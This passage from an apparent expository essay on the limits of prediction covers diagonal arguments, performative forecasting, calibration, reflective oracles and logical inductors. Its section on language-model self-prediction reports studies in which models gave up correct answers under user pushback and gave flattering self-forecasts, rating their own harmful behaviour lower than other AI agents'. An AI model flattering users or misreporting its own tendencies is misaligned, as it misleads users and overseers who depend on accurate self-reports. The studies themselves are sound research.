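3. Let e = s(v, v). Running e on y means running v on the inputs v and y, which means running h(s(v, v)) on y. Since s(v, v) is e, this is the same as running h(e) on y.

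A programmer can write a program as though its own code were available as data, because the theorem guarantees that some real program behaves that way. Such a program can correctly print its own length or count how many times it uses the letter "e", so self-reference alone is not an obstacle.

### A program that contradicts its predictor

The trouble starts when a program uses its own code to do the opposite of a forecast. Suppose P is a predictor that takes the code of any program and always returns 0 or 1 as its forecast of what that program will print. We can then build a program D with three instructions:

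1. Get your own code, d.
2. Run P on d.
3. If P returns 0, print 1. If P returns 1, print 0.

D prints 1 − P(d), so P is wrong about D. The proof holds for any P that always finishes, regardless of how it works or how long it takes. D is a contrarian device that computes the forecast itself, so nobody has to supply it.

A predictor could run the program it is given and report what the program prints. If the program is D, then D runs the predictor, which runs D again, and so on. D never prints anything, and the predictor never answers. The predictor makes no wrong forecast about D only because it makes no forecast at all. So a predictor for all programs must either get some program wrong or sometimes fail to answer.

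The proof also limits how early a general predictor can answer. If P takes a million steps to make its forecast about D, D runs those million steps and then takes a few more to print the opposite. Another predictor can get D right by running it to the end and reporting the result, but that takes at least as long as D does, and we can build a different program to contradict the new predictor. Many programs have shortcuts, like the formula for the sum, but no single predictor can give a correct answer in advance for every program.

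Syrakos says that the halting problem, telling whether a program will ever stop, has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. Answering it may mean watching a program forever, whereas anyone with enough time can calculate a program's first trillion steps. The distinction is fair, but D does not need endless time. If P must answer by a deadline, D also runs for a limited time, and P still predicts it wrongly. As with the two bulbs, an outsider can predict D correctly if D does not calculate the outsider's forecast.

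This kind of proof is called a diagonal argument, and a table shows why. Suppose there are three predictors, and we build a program to contradict each of them.

| Program | Forecast by P₁ | Forecast by P₂ | Forecast by P₃ | What it prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D₂ | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| D₃ | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

The last column reverses the bold entries on the diagonal, so it differs from each predictor's column in at least one row. Each predictor here is right about the two programs we built to contradict the others. Yanofsky proves the general version in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*. If f(t, t) is the entry on the diagonal and α is a rule without a fixed point, then g(t) = α(f(t, t)) cannot match any column. This works for any number of possible outputs, and the same argument shows that no list can include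 every set of whole numbers. Yanofsky also points out that the reversed entries don't have to lie on the diagonal, as long as every column has one, and asks whether self-reference is essential to such proofs.

Kleene's theorem does not conflict with this, but it holds only because some programs never finish. Let h turn any program e into one that runs e and prints the opposite of its output. By the theorem, some e does the same as h(e). No output is its own opposite, so this e must never print anything. Then h(e) also prints nothing, because it waits forever for an output to reverse.

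*Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, misapplies Kleene's theorem to argue that no computable method can predict a certain series of sets. It then claims to settle P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Altman assumes that each machine in the series gives an answer for every string in a finite collection. A predictor can therefore run the machine on every string and work out the set from the results, which contradicts Altman's theorem. Kleene's theorem needs a list that includes programs that never finish, but Altman applies it to machines that all finish. The claim about P versus NP depends on Altman's theorem, so it fails too.

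A second preprint is sounder but adds little to the theory. In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) propose a laboratory version of D. A predictor with a fixed deadline receives a full description of an experiment and forecasts which of two detectors will register a single photon. Before the photon is measured, a controller reads the forecast and adjusts the light's path so that the other detector registers it. They say that the predictor's failure comes from computation, not quantum physics, and that an ordinary computer could produce it.

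Wani and colleagues' practical advice is more useful. Some quantum computers may come to rely on programs that predict and correct the machine's behaviour during a run. For these, they recommend blocking any route by which a forecast made from the description of the current run could affect that run's result. Engineers could still record the description, check it or use it to set up later runs. This makes the controller less flexible, because it can no longer act on everything the predictor computes.

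### Wolpert's inference devices

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit on prediction without referring to programs. He described an inference device only by how someone sets it up and whether its conclusion is "yes" or "no". The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion. No device can infer the opposite of its own conclusion, because its "yes" would be correct only if its conclusion were "no". *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a blog post on the result, illustrates the limit with a question much like the one Ismael puts to an oracle.

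The result makes no assumptions about speed, memory or the laws of physics, so it would also apply to a better computer. But the fact that the device cannot infer is about its own conclusion. A second device may be able to infer that fact, and the first may still be excellent at predicting other things, such as the paths of comets.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each infer the other's conclusions if we can set them up independently. Suppose we set up device A to report whether B's conclusion is "yes", and B to report whether A's conclusion is "no". A is right only if the two conclusions match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

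### When the avoider simulates the predictor

*Laplace's Demon* also points out that a prediction about tomorrow might take more than a day to compute, in which case nobody could hear it in time to defy it.

In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person could prove a prediction wrong without hearing it. In his example, a predictor tries to forecast what another person, the avoider, will choose, and keeps the forecast secret. The avoider wants to prove the forecast wrong and has the same data, knowledge of scientific laws and ability to calculate as the predictor. The avoider can therefore repeat the predictor's calculation, learn the forecast and choose something else. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if determinism is true.

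David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both the predictor and the avoider could finish their calculations. How much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. If each can only work by simulating the other step by step, the predictor needs more steps than the avoider to follow the avoider's reasoning to its end, while the avoider needs more steps than the predictor to reach the forecast and then reverse it. Either could finish with enough extra time, but they can't both have more time than the other.

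If the predictor can take a billion steps and the avoider only a million, the avoider runs out of time and has to choose in some other way, which the predictor can forecast. If these limits are reversed, the avoider can work out any forecast the predictor finishes and then defy it. Scriven's argument therefore shows that a predictor cannot count on being right about someone who can repeat its whole calculation in time, not that any choice is unpredictable in principle. Sealing a forecast in an envelope doesn't protect it if the person it is about can work out what it says. The predictor would need information or computing power that the avoider lacks.

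### Can language models predict their own answers?

Researchers can test self-prediction directly in language models, the programs behind chatbots. They can ask a model how it would answer a question, put the question to it in a separate conversation, and compare the forecast with the answer. The forecast never reaches the second conversation, so it can't affect the answer. If a model has some special access to its own workings, it should predict its own answers better than another model can.

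Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models to predict features of their answers, such as the second letter or whether the answer would be an even number. They didn't ask for the whole answer because a model could then simply answer the question. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on new kinds of questions without letting it write out its reasoning. They also trained other models on the same examples, to compare each model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

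| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More training examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. But the training mattered a great deal. Before it, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6 per cent of the time, and the models in general did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point over its competitors.

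In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. Its predictions therefore seem to have drawn on something more up to date than the self-prediction examples it had learned from.

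Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first computing internally what they would output and then picking out the feature in question. On this account, a model does most of the computation needed to answer before it makes the prediction. That would explain why the models did badly on long answers. They could not beat simple guessing at predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be positive. They also had no advantage in predicting when they would change an answer that a user questioned. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

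Similarity may explain part of a model's advantage in predicting itself. A model is more like itself than like any other model, so it might predict itself well for the same reason that it would predict a near-copy well. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models show introspection beyond this effect. They asked 21 models about grammar and about which word would come next, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, but attributes it to the concepts each model has learned, not to awareness of its own processes.

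Several later studies have not found a reliable advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found none when models predicted whether their own answers would be correct. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict it more than explanations by other models do, even stronger ones. This is weaker evidence about forecasting, because a model explaining an answer may be able to draw on reasoning it has already written. However, the advantage also appeared in a family of models that don't write out their reasoning.

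Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) show in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that language models can fail to predict their own answers even to simple problems. They took an arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved correctly, with the answer 623, and added a short misleading statement. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini in all ten. Both models said no when asked whether the added text would change their answers. Accuracy alone can be a misleading score for such predictions. If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, the model can be right 95 per cent of the time by always saying no. The researchers therefore measured how much better each model did than a simple guess of this kind.

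Further training improved the scores of all three models that received it, but did not consistently make a model better than others at predicting its own behaviour. A version of Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. However, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. General ability seems to matter at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself.

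Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked for a broader forecast of how often a model would behave in a certain way across many situations. One of their nine tests measured, for each of a range of academic subjects, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then scored how well different forecasts tracked the differences between situations, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship.

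| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The other models in the fourth row also received the exact questions. The forecasts evidently captured something about how AI systems behave, but little about how the models differed from one another. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the forecasts more flattering. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the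 results were too uncertain to rule out a small one.

These findings are compatible with the advantage in *Looking Inward*. A model can work out the first few letters of one answer while it processes the question, but it cannot work out in the same way how often it would give in to users across hundreds of conversations, because no single calculation inside the model contains that rate. Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation, but did not test it by looking inside the models.

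They also trained four models on records of their own behaviour, to teach them about themselves. The models became better at the kind of forecast they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their forecasts partly described their old behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because accurate training data would have to describe the model that results from training on it. Researchers could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that would change the behaviour again, and nothing guarantees that the process will settle. The problem may be minor when training changes a model only slightly. Zeng and colleagues updated their records during training and found no significant difference from using the original ones.

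## When can an announced forecast still be right?

A rule that pushes the outcome away from a numerical forecast, such as a price, a share of the vote or a chance of rain, can still leave one number that comes true. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe two papers from 1954 that answered him. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. All three concluded that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect, as long as a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

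### Simon's drawing argument

If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, we can graph them in a square, with the announced forecast p along the bottom and the outcome R(p) up the side. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast. The graph of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there R(p) = p.

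Let g(p) = R(p) − p be the gap between outcome and forecast. At p = 0 the gap is R(0), which is at least 0. At p = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which is at most 0. If g is continuous, it must therefore equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is right. For forecasts made of several numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this argument.

The outcomes have to stay inside the square, meaning within the same bounded range as the forecasts. In the physics exam with the falling pencil, the rule R(p) = p + 0.45 is continuous, but the timer has no highest reading, so the graph runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. The two-bulb device fails for a different reason. There are no values between "green" and "red", so its graph can jump from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it.

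Suppose a town forecasts the share of its drivers who will take the bridge tomorrow, and a higher forecast sends more of them to the tunnel. If the town announces p, the share that takes the bridge is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0 is too low, because 80 per cent of drivers then take the bridge, and a forecast of 1 is too high, because only 30 per cent do. The forecast is right when R(p) = p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If the town announces 53.3 per cent, 53.3 per cent of drivers take the bridge.

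### Finding the number

The town could look for the fixed point by announcing a forecast, seeing what happens and using that outcome as the next day's forecast. The table shows the results for the bridge and for a second rule, R(p) = 1 − p, both starting from a forecast of 0.

| Day | Forecast when R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p | Forecast when R(p) = 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
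| 4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0 |

For the bridge, each forecast is half as far from 0.533 as the one before, and on the other side of it. The second rule also has a fixed point, 0.5, but re-forecasting never reaches it unless it starts there. A forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.7 and then back to 0.3, so the error never shrinks. The problem is the procedure, because a forecaster who averages the last forecast with the last outcome gets (p + (1 − p))/2 = 0.5 at once.

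Plain re-forecasting always works if R is a contraction, which means that any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most a fixed fraction of that change. For the bridge, the fraction is one half. Retraining a machine-learning model on data it has influenced can converge for a similar reason.

A forecaster who knows R can also use the drawing argument to search for a correct forecast. At p = 0.5 the bridge rule gives 0.55, which is above the diagonal, and at p = 0.75 it gives 0.425, which is below, so the graph crosses the diagonal somewhere between. Testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the crossing narrows the range to about a millionth of its original width in twenty steps. This works for one number but not for several at once, because the difference between outcome and forecast then has no single sign to show which half to keep. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting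 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but didn't give an efficient way to find one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The forecaster needs to know how people will respond, including how many will believe the forecast. Suppose half the town's drivers ignore it, and 70 per cent of those always take the bridge. The rule becomes the average of 0.8 − 0.5p and 0.7, which is 0.75 − 0.25p, and the fixed point moves to 0.6. If the town still announces 0.533, about 62 per cent of drivers take the bridge. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed forecasters had all this information, and that without it forecasters may never find the correct forecast even though it exists. The paper also cites Rothschild's 1964 model of farm prices, in which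 a perfect public forecast lets the price settle into equilibrium after some swings, provided that the equilibrium is stable, but with an imperfect forecast the price never reaches equilibrium.

Palacio-Vera is more optimistic in his own model, where people revise their expectations after each mistake. He divides them into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. He finds that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everybody is a tracker, the main obstacle is getting people to believe the forecast. If everyone does, it can come true even where no correct private forecast was available.

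There may also be several fixed points. Suppose a bank's regulator forecasts that a share p of depositors will withdraw their money, and the share that does so is R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true. A forecast of 0.4 leads to withdrawals of about 35 per cent, and a forecast of 0.6 leads to about 65 per cent. If the regulator repeatedly replaces the forecast with the resulting share, it falls towards 0 in the first case and rises towards 1 in the second. By choosing which correct forecast to announce, the regulator also chooses whether the bank survives, much as the oracle in the room with the heater could choose among true answers.

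Continuity is an idealisation, since a town has a whole number of drivers. With 1,000 of them, the graph moves in steps of at least 0.001 and may jump across the diagonal without touching it, in which case no forecast is exactly right. Some forecast is still right to within one driver if the drivers change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, but every forecast may be far off if they all change their minds at the same number.

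Uncertainty can prevent a public forecast from being correct even in models with smooth behaviour. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work in a model of a whole economy. Jordan found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

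### Learning how the world responds

A forecaster who doesn't know R may be able to learn it. *Introspective Forecasting* (Michael, 2015) studies this for forecasts that are labels, such as "pass" and "fail", so continuity doesn't help. In the paper's model, the forecaster observes a situation and announces a label, the announcement becomes part of the situation, and the world then moves to its next state. Each situation has its own response rule.

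A hypothetical school tells each of 100 pupils whether they will pass an exam. Sixty will get the same result whatever the school says, 25 will get the result it forecasts, and 15 will get the opposite. The school can be right about the first 85 but must be wrong about the other 15. Michael proves that, in general, the best possible accuracy equals the share of situations whose response rule has a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when announced.

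He also shows that an opponent with only two reactions can reduce that share to zero. The opponent makes it snow if the forecaster announces "rain", and makes it rain after any other announcement. Every forecast is then wrong, however many labels there are. The opponent only has to be able to produce both kinds of weather and to tell an announcement of "rain" from the others.

The forecaster learns less from its mistakes than in ordinary learning. When a program that sorts photographs calls a cat a dog, it can learn the right answer from the correct label. But if the school tells a pupil "pass" and the pupil fails, the school learns only that "pass" was wrong. "Fail" might have been wrong too, because the pupil might have passed to spite it. In Michael's solution, the forecaster announces labels at random during training, as a clinical trial assigns treatments, and records what follows each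 one. It uses these records to learn a model of how the world responds to its announcements. For each new case, it tries the labels in this model and announces the first that comes true there.

This works efficiently whenever a program can learn from before-and-after examples how the world changes. The work required grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. If only one label in a thousand would come true and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, a hundred trials have at most a one-in-ten chance of finding it. The search can be much faster for the town with the bridge because nearby forecasts have nearby outcomes, so each trial gives information about many other forecasts. More work is also needed when few situations have any correct forecast.

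Learning how the world changes is sufficient, but Michael shows that it isn't always necessary. A forecaster asked only about things that never vary can be right without understanding anything else. Learning how the world changes becomes necessary if the things the forecaster may have to predict would together describe the whole next situation. When several forecasts would come true, Michael suggests that later versions pick one at random, to address Simon's concern that a forecaster could manipulate people through its choice.

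### A device that responds to probabilities

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, so the drawing argument also applies to it. Suppose the two-bulb device has a dial instead of buttons, and the predictor uses it to set p, the announced chance that the green bulb will light. R(p) is now the actual chance of green after that announcement. If the device lights the green bulb with chance 1 − p, a higher forecast makes green less likely, but a predictor who sets the dial to 0.5 is right, because green then lights half the time.

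A threshold device responds abruptly. It lights the green bulb exactly when the announced chance of green is below 1/2, and the red bulb otherwise:

R(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and R(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

This rule has no fixed point. If the announced chance of green is below 1/2, green always lights, so the correct chance is 1. If the announced chance is 1/2 or more, red always lights, so the correct chance is 0. In Simon's square, the graph runs along the top edge to the middle, then drops to the bottom edge and continues from there, jumping across the diagonal without meeting it.

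The device needs perfect precision to do this. Suppose it misreads the dial by up to 0.01 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. At a setting of 0.5, the reading falls below 0.5 half the time, so the green light comes on half the time and the forecast is right. A little noise turns the jump into a steep but continuous slope, which has to cross the diagonal. Physical devices and human audiences usually have some such noise, but a computer program that reads a number from a file may have none.

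### Calibration against a contrarian nature

A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 70 per cent was wrong, so statisticians judge such forecasts in groups. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other number it uses. Calibration is a weak test of skill. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces 50 per cent is calibrated but tells people very little. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on forecasting mathematical facts, also points out that a forecaster can cheat. For example, if too few of its 80 per cent forecasts have come true, it can raise the average by giving 80 per cent to things it is sure of.

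Even so, no deterministic forecaster can be sure of passing. The statistician David Oakes proved this in 1985, and Philip Dawid gave a simple illustration that in effect runs the threshold device every day. An opponent, traditionally called nature, works out each day's forecast, then sends rain if the forecast is below 50 per cent and keeps the day dry otherwise. It therefore rains on every day with a forecast of 30 per cent and on no day with a forecast of 60 per cent. Every forecast value the forecaster uses differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help if nature can repeat the calculation, and the predictor in Scriven's argument had the same difficulty.

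In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way around this by letting the forecaster randomise. Each day the forecaster assigns probabilities to the forecasts it might announce, then draws one at random. An adversary who chooses the weather may know the method, the whole history and even today's probabilities, but must choose before the draw. The forecaster can then get as close to perfect calibration as it likes, whatever the adversary chooses.

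A short proof by the game theorist Sergiu Hart shows why the order of moves matters. Suppose the forecaster uses only whole percentages, and nature must declare its chance of rain each morning. The forecaster could then stay calibrated to within about half a point in the long run by announcing the nearest percentage. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, moving first is no disadvantage as long as the opponent learns only the first mover's probabilities, not the move drawn from them. So the forecaster has some random method that does equally well without hearing nature's declaration. The proof no longer applies if nature sees the drawn forecast before acting.

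A forecaster could toss a coin each day to choose between announcing 49 and 51 per cent. If the weather is settled before the toss, it cannot depend on which number is chosen, with rain on the 49 per cent days and sunshine on the others. It could rain every day, but Foster and Vohra's forecaster would then respond to the record by announcing higher numbers. A threshold device, however, responds to the announced number. It lights the green bulb after every 49 per cent forecast of green and the red bulb after every 51 per cent forecast, so both groups of forecasts are wrong by 51 points.

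Foster and Vohra's forecaster therefore succeeds against an opponent that can predict its method, but not against a system that reacts to its announcements. Their condition in effect keeps the forecast secret until the outcome is fixed, so publishing it cannot affect the outcome.

### Gentler tests

Perdomo claims that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, however their forecasts affect the outcomes. He allows the outcome to depend on the announced number through a rule that has jumps and that the forecaster doesn't know, which seems to include the threshold device. The claim still holds because his concrete guarantees for forecast-dependent checks use a less strict test than ordinary calibration. The checks must be continuous in the forecast, so their results can't differ much between forecasts of 49 and 51 per cent.

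The forecaster with the coin passes a check of this kind. Its announcements average 50 per cent, and the threshold device lights the green bulb after half of them, so a check that groups together all the forecasts near 50 per cent finds nothing wrong. But a check that separates the forecasts below 50 from the rest would show that the bulb was green after every forecast below 50 and red after all the others.

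How much this matters depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who prepares a little more for rain with each percentage point loses almost nothing, but someone who bets on green whenever the forecast is at least 50 per cent loses every bet.

Perdomo builds such a forecaster from methods that make one forecast at a time and stay accurate on gentle tests, even against an opponent that sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. He runs one of these methods for n rounds and keeps the forecasting rule from each round. For every later case, the finished forecaster picks one of those n rules at random and announces that rule's forecast. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the observations halves it. This procedure is the search method that the 1954 papers lacked, and it doesn't require knowing R.

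Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every continuous test and still explain none of the variation in the outcomes. For example, suppose a device lights the green bulb with exactly the announced probability, so that R(p) = p. A forecaster that always announces 50 per cent is then perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its forecasts which bulb will light, even though an announcement of 100 per cent would have been right every time.

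### Reflective oracles

For a program that contradicts its predictor, there is a similar escape through probability. The program D ran a predictor on its own code and printed the opposite, which defeated every predictor that always answers 0 or 1. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, allow the predictor to answer at random in some cases. Their oracle is an imaginary machine that programs can consult while they run. A program may ask it whether some program M, which may itself consult the oracle and toss coins, has more than a chance p of printing 1. For programs that are certain to finish and print 0 or 1, the rules are:

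- if the chance is above p, the oracle answers 1 ("yes");
- if the chance is below p, it answers 0 ("no");
- if the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M's own probability of printing 1 is more than 1/2, then prints the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then M prints 1 with probability 1 − q.

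1. Suppose 1 − q is above 1/2. The oracle must answer 1 every time, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which is not above 1/2.
2. Suppose 1 − q is below 1/2. The oracle must answer 0 every time, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is not below 1/2.
3. The only possibility left is 1 − q = 1/2, so q = 1/2. The oracle answers at random, which the rules allow at exactly this value, and M prints 1 half the time.

The same steps work for other thresholds. If M queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 and prints the opposite of the answer, the oracle has to return 1 with probability 0.7, so M prints 1 with probability 0.3. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which applies reflective oracles to multi-agent learning, uses the same example of a program that contradicts its oracle.

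M is a threshold device, since it is built to print 1 when its chance of printing 1 is not above 1/2. It can be forecast because the oracle may answer either way, with any probability, when that chance is exactly 1/2. In Simon's square, M's graph therefore has a vertical line at p = 1/2 from the top edge to the bottom, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Brouwer's, covers rules like this one, which allow a range of outcomes for some inputs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a version of the theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist in a setting extended to games whose rules the players may not know.

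M receives the oracle's answer before it prints anything, but it can't make the oracle wrong. The oracle's answer is about M's chance of printing 1 over all the answers the oracle might have given. That chance is 1/2 whichever answer M receives and contradicts. Foster and Vohra's forecaster loses in a situation that looks similar because its forecasts are judged by what happens after a given announcement. An announcement of 51 per cent counts as wrong if the bulb never turns green after it.

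If a program could calculate q instead of asking the oracle for an answer, it could print 0 when q was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and no value of q would then fit the rules. So no ordinary program can calculate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracles are still limit computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that approach the right probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. It also shows that programs can't use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem, because the random answers remove too much information.

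Fallenstein and colleagues developed these oracles for games between programs. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't, and two programs that simulate each other will run forever. If each instead queries a reflective oracle about which side of the coin has the better expected payoff, the oracle's answers are consistent only if both programs show heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither program can do better by changing only its own play. Fallenstein and colleagues show that programs using the oracle this way reach a Nash equilibrium in any such game, with the oracle supplying the randomness.

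Solomonoff induction is an idealised way to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. It combines the forecasts of a huge class of programs and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Earlier researchers showed that it can fail to learn even a simple pattern, in which every second bit repeats the one before, when an opponent uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the other bits. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a version whose programs may consult a reflective oracle does learn the pattern, whatever bits the opponent chooses.

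She also proves that this predictor is calibrated on every possible sequence, if the test uses continuous weights. Suppose its forecasts in some range were too low on average. A program that copied the predictor but raised each forecast in that range slightly would gain on it without limit. That program belongs to the predictor's class, because programs in the class can use the oracle to look up the predictor's own forecasts. But the predictor gives weight to every program in its class, which caps how much any of them can gain on it. So the average error must shrink to zero, as long as forecasts in that range keep coming.

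A threshold device produces a 1 whenever the announced chance of a 1 is below 1/2. If a predictor kept giving it forecasts below 0.4, a 1 would follow each of them, and the average error would stay far from zero. Kusum's theorem rules that out, so such forecasts must eventually stop. The same goes for forecasts above 0.6, and for any other margin around 1/2, so the forecasts approach 1/2. They never become right in the strict sense, because the device's response to each one is still certain.

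### Logical inductors

Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is a program that a computer could run, although not a practical one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, designed it to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents stands for a probability of 80 per cent. The program sets new prices each day, and it counts as a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them.

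Statements can refer to the market itself, so for each day n we can write the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents." If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share gains 90 cents. If prices repeatedly differed from 80 cents by such margins, a trader could collect these gains forever. *Logical Induction*, the longer paper on the same work, proves that the prices of such sentences converge to the 80-cent threshold as n grows.

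The rules require traders' orders to change continuously with the price, so traders can't rely on the profit that still seems available however close the price gets. At 79.9 cents, for example, the sentence is true, and a share bought at that price gains 20.1 cents. But a trader who wants to buy at 79.9 cents and sell at 80.1 must place no order at some price in between, and the market can settle there. This is the drawing argument again, with the trader's order in place of the gap between outcome and forecast.

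Once a sentence's day is over, anyone can look up that day's price and see whether the sentence is true. Its price on later days therefore moves towards $1 if it is true and $0 if it is false. The price of about 80 cents is the one on the day the sentence refers to. *Logical Induction* also proves that the average difference between these same-day prices and the truth repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. Since the prices are near 80 cents, the share of these sentences that are true repeatedly returns to about 80 per cent. The price is therefore slightly below the threshold on most days, and at or slightly above it on the others.

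Dawid's objection still applies to a check with an exact cutoff. If you sort the sentences by whether their price was below 80 cents, all of those below are true and all the rest are false. A logical inductor is a deterministic program, so it could not have avoided this. Like Perdomo's forecaster, it passes only checks that vary gradually with the price.

A logical inductor's guarantee about average error is weaker than Kusum's. Its average error is certain to keep returning to zero, but it may move away in between unless the inductor learns how its earlier forecasts turned out before making the next one. Kusum's predictor sees each bit before forecasting the next, and its average error converges to zero.

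## How does simulating each option let a predictor choose?

Nobody can announce a correct forecast to the two-bulb device, but anyone who knows the wiring can choose which bulb lights. Someone who wants the red bulb to light works out what each button would do, finds that the green button lights the red bulb, and presses it. In this "what if" strategy, the chooser simulates the consequences of each option, scores them and takes the best. A chooser is any person or machine that selects among options, whether or not it also makes forecasts.

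The strategy has five steps:

1. List the options.
2. Set a model of the world to match the present, and put one option into it as a given fact.
3. Run the model forward and record what happens.
4. Score the result, then return to step 2 with the next option until none are left.
5. Take the option with the highest score, using a fixed rule for ties, such as taking the one listed first.

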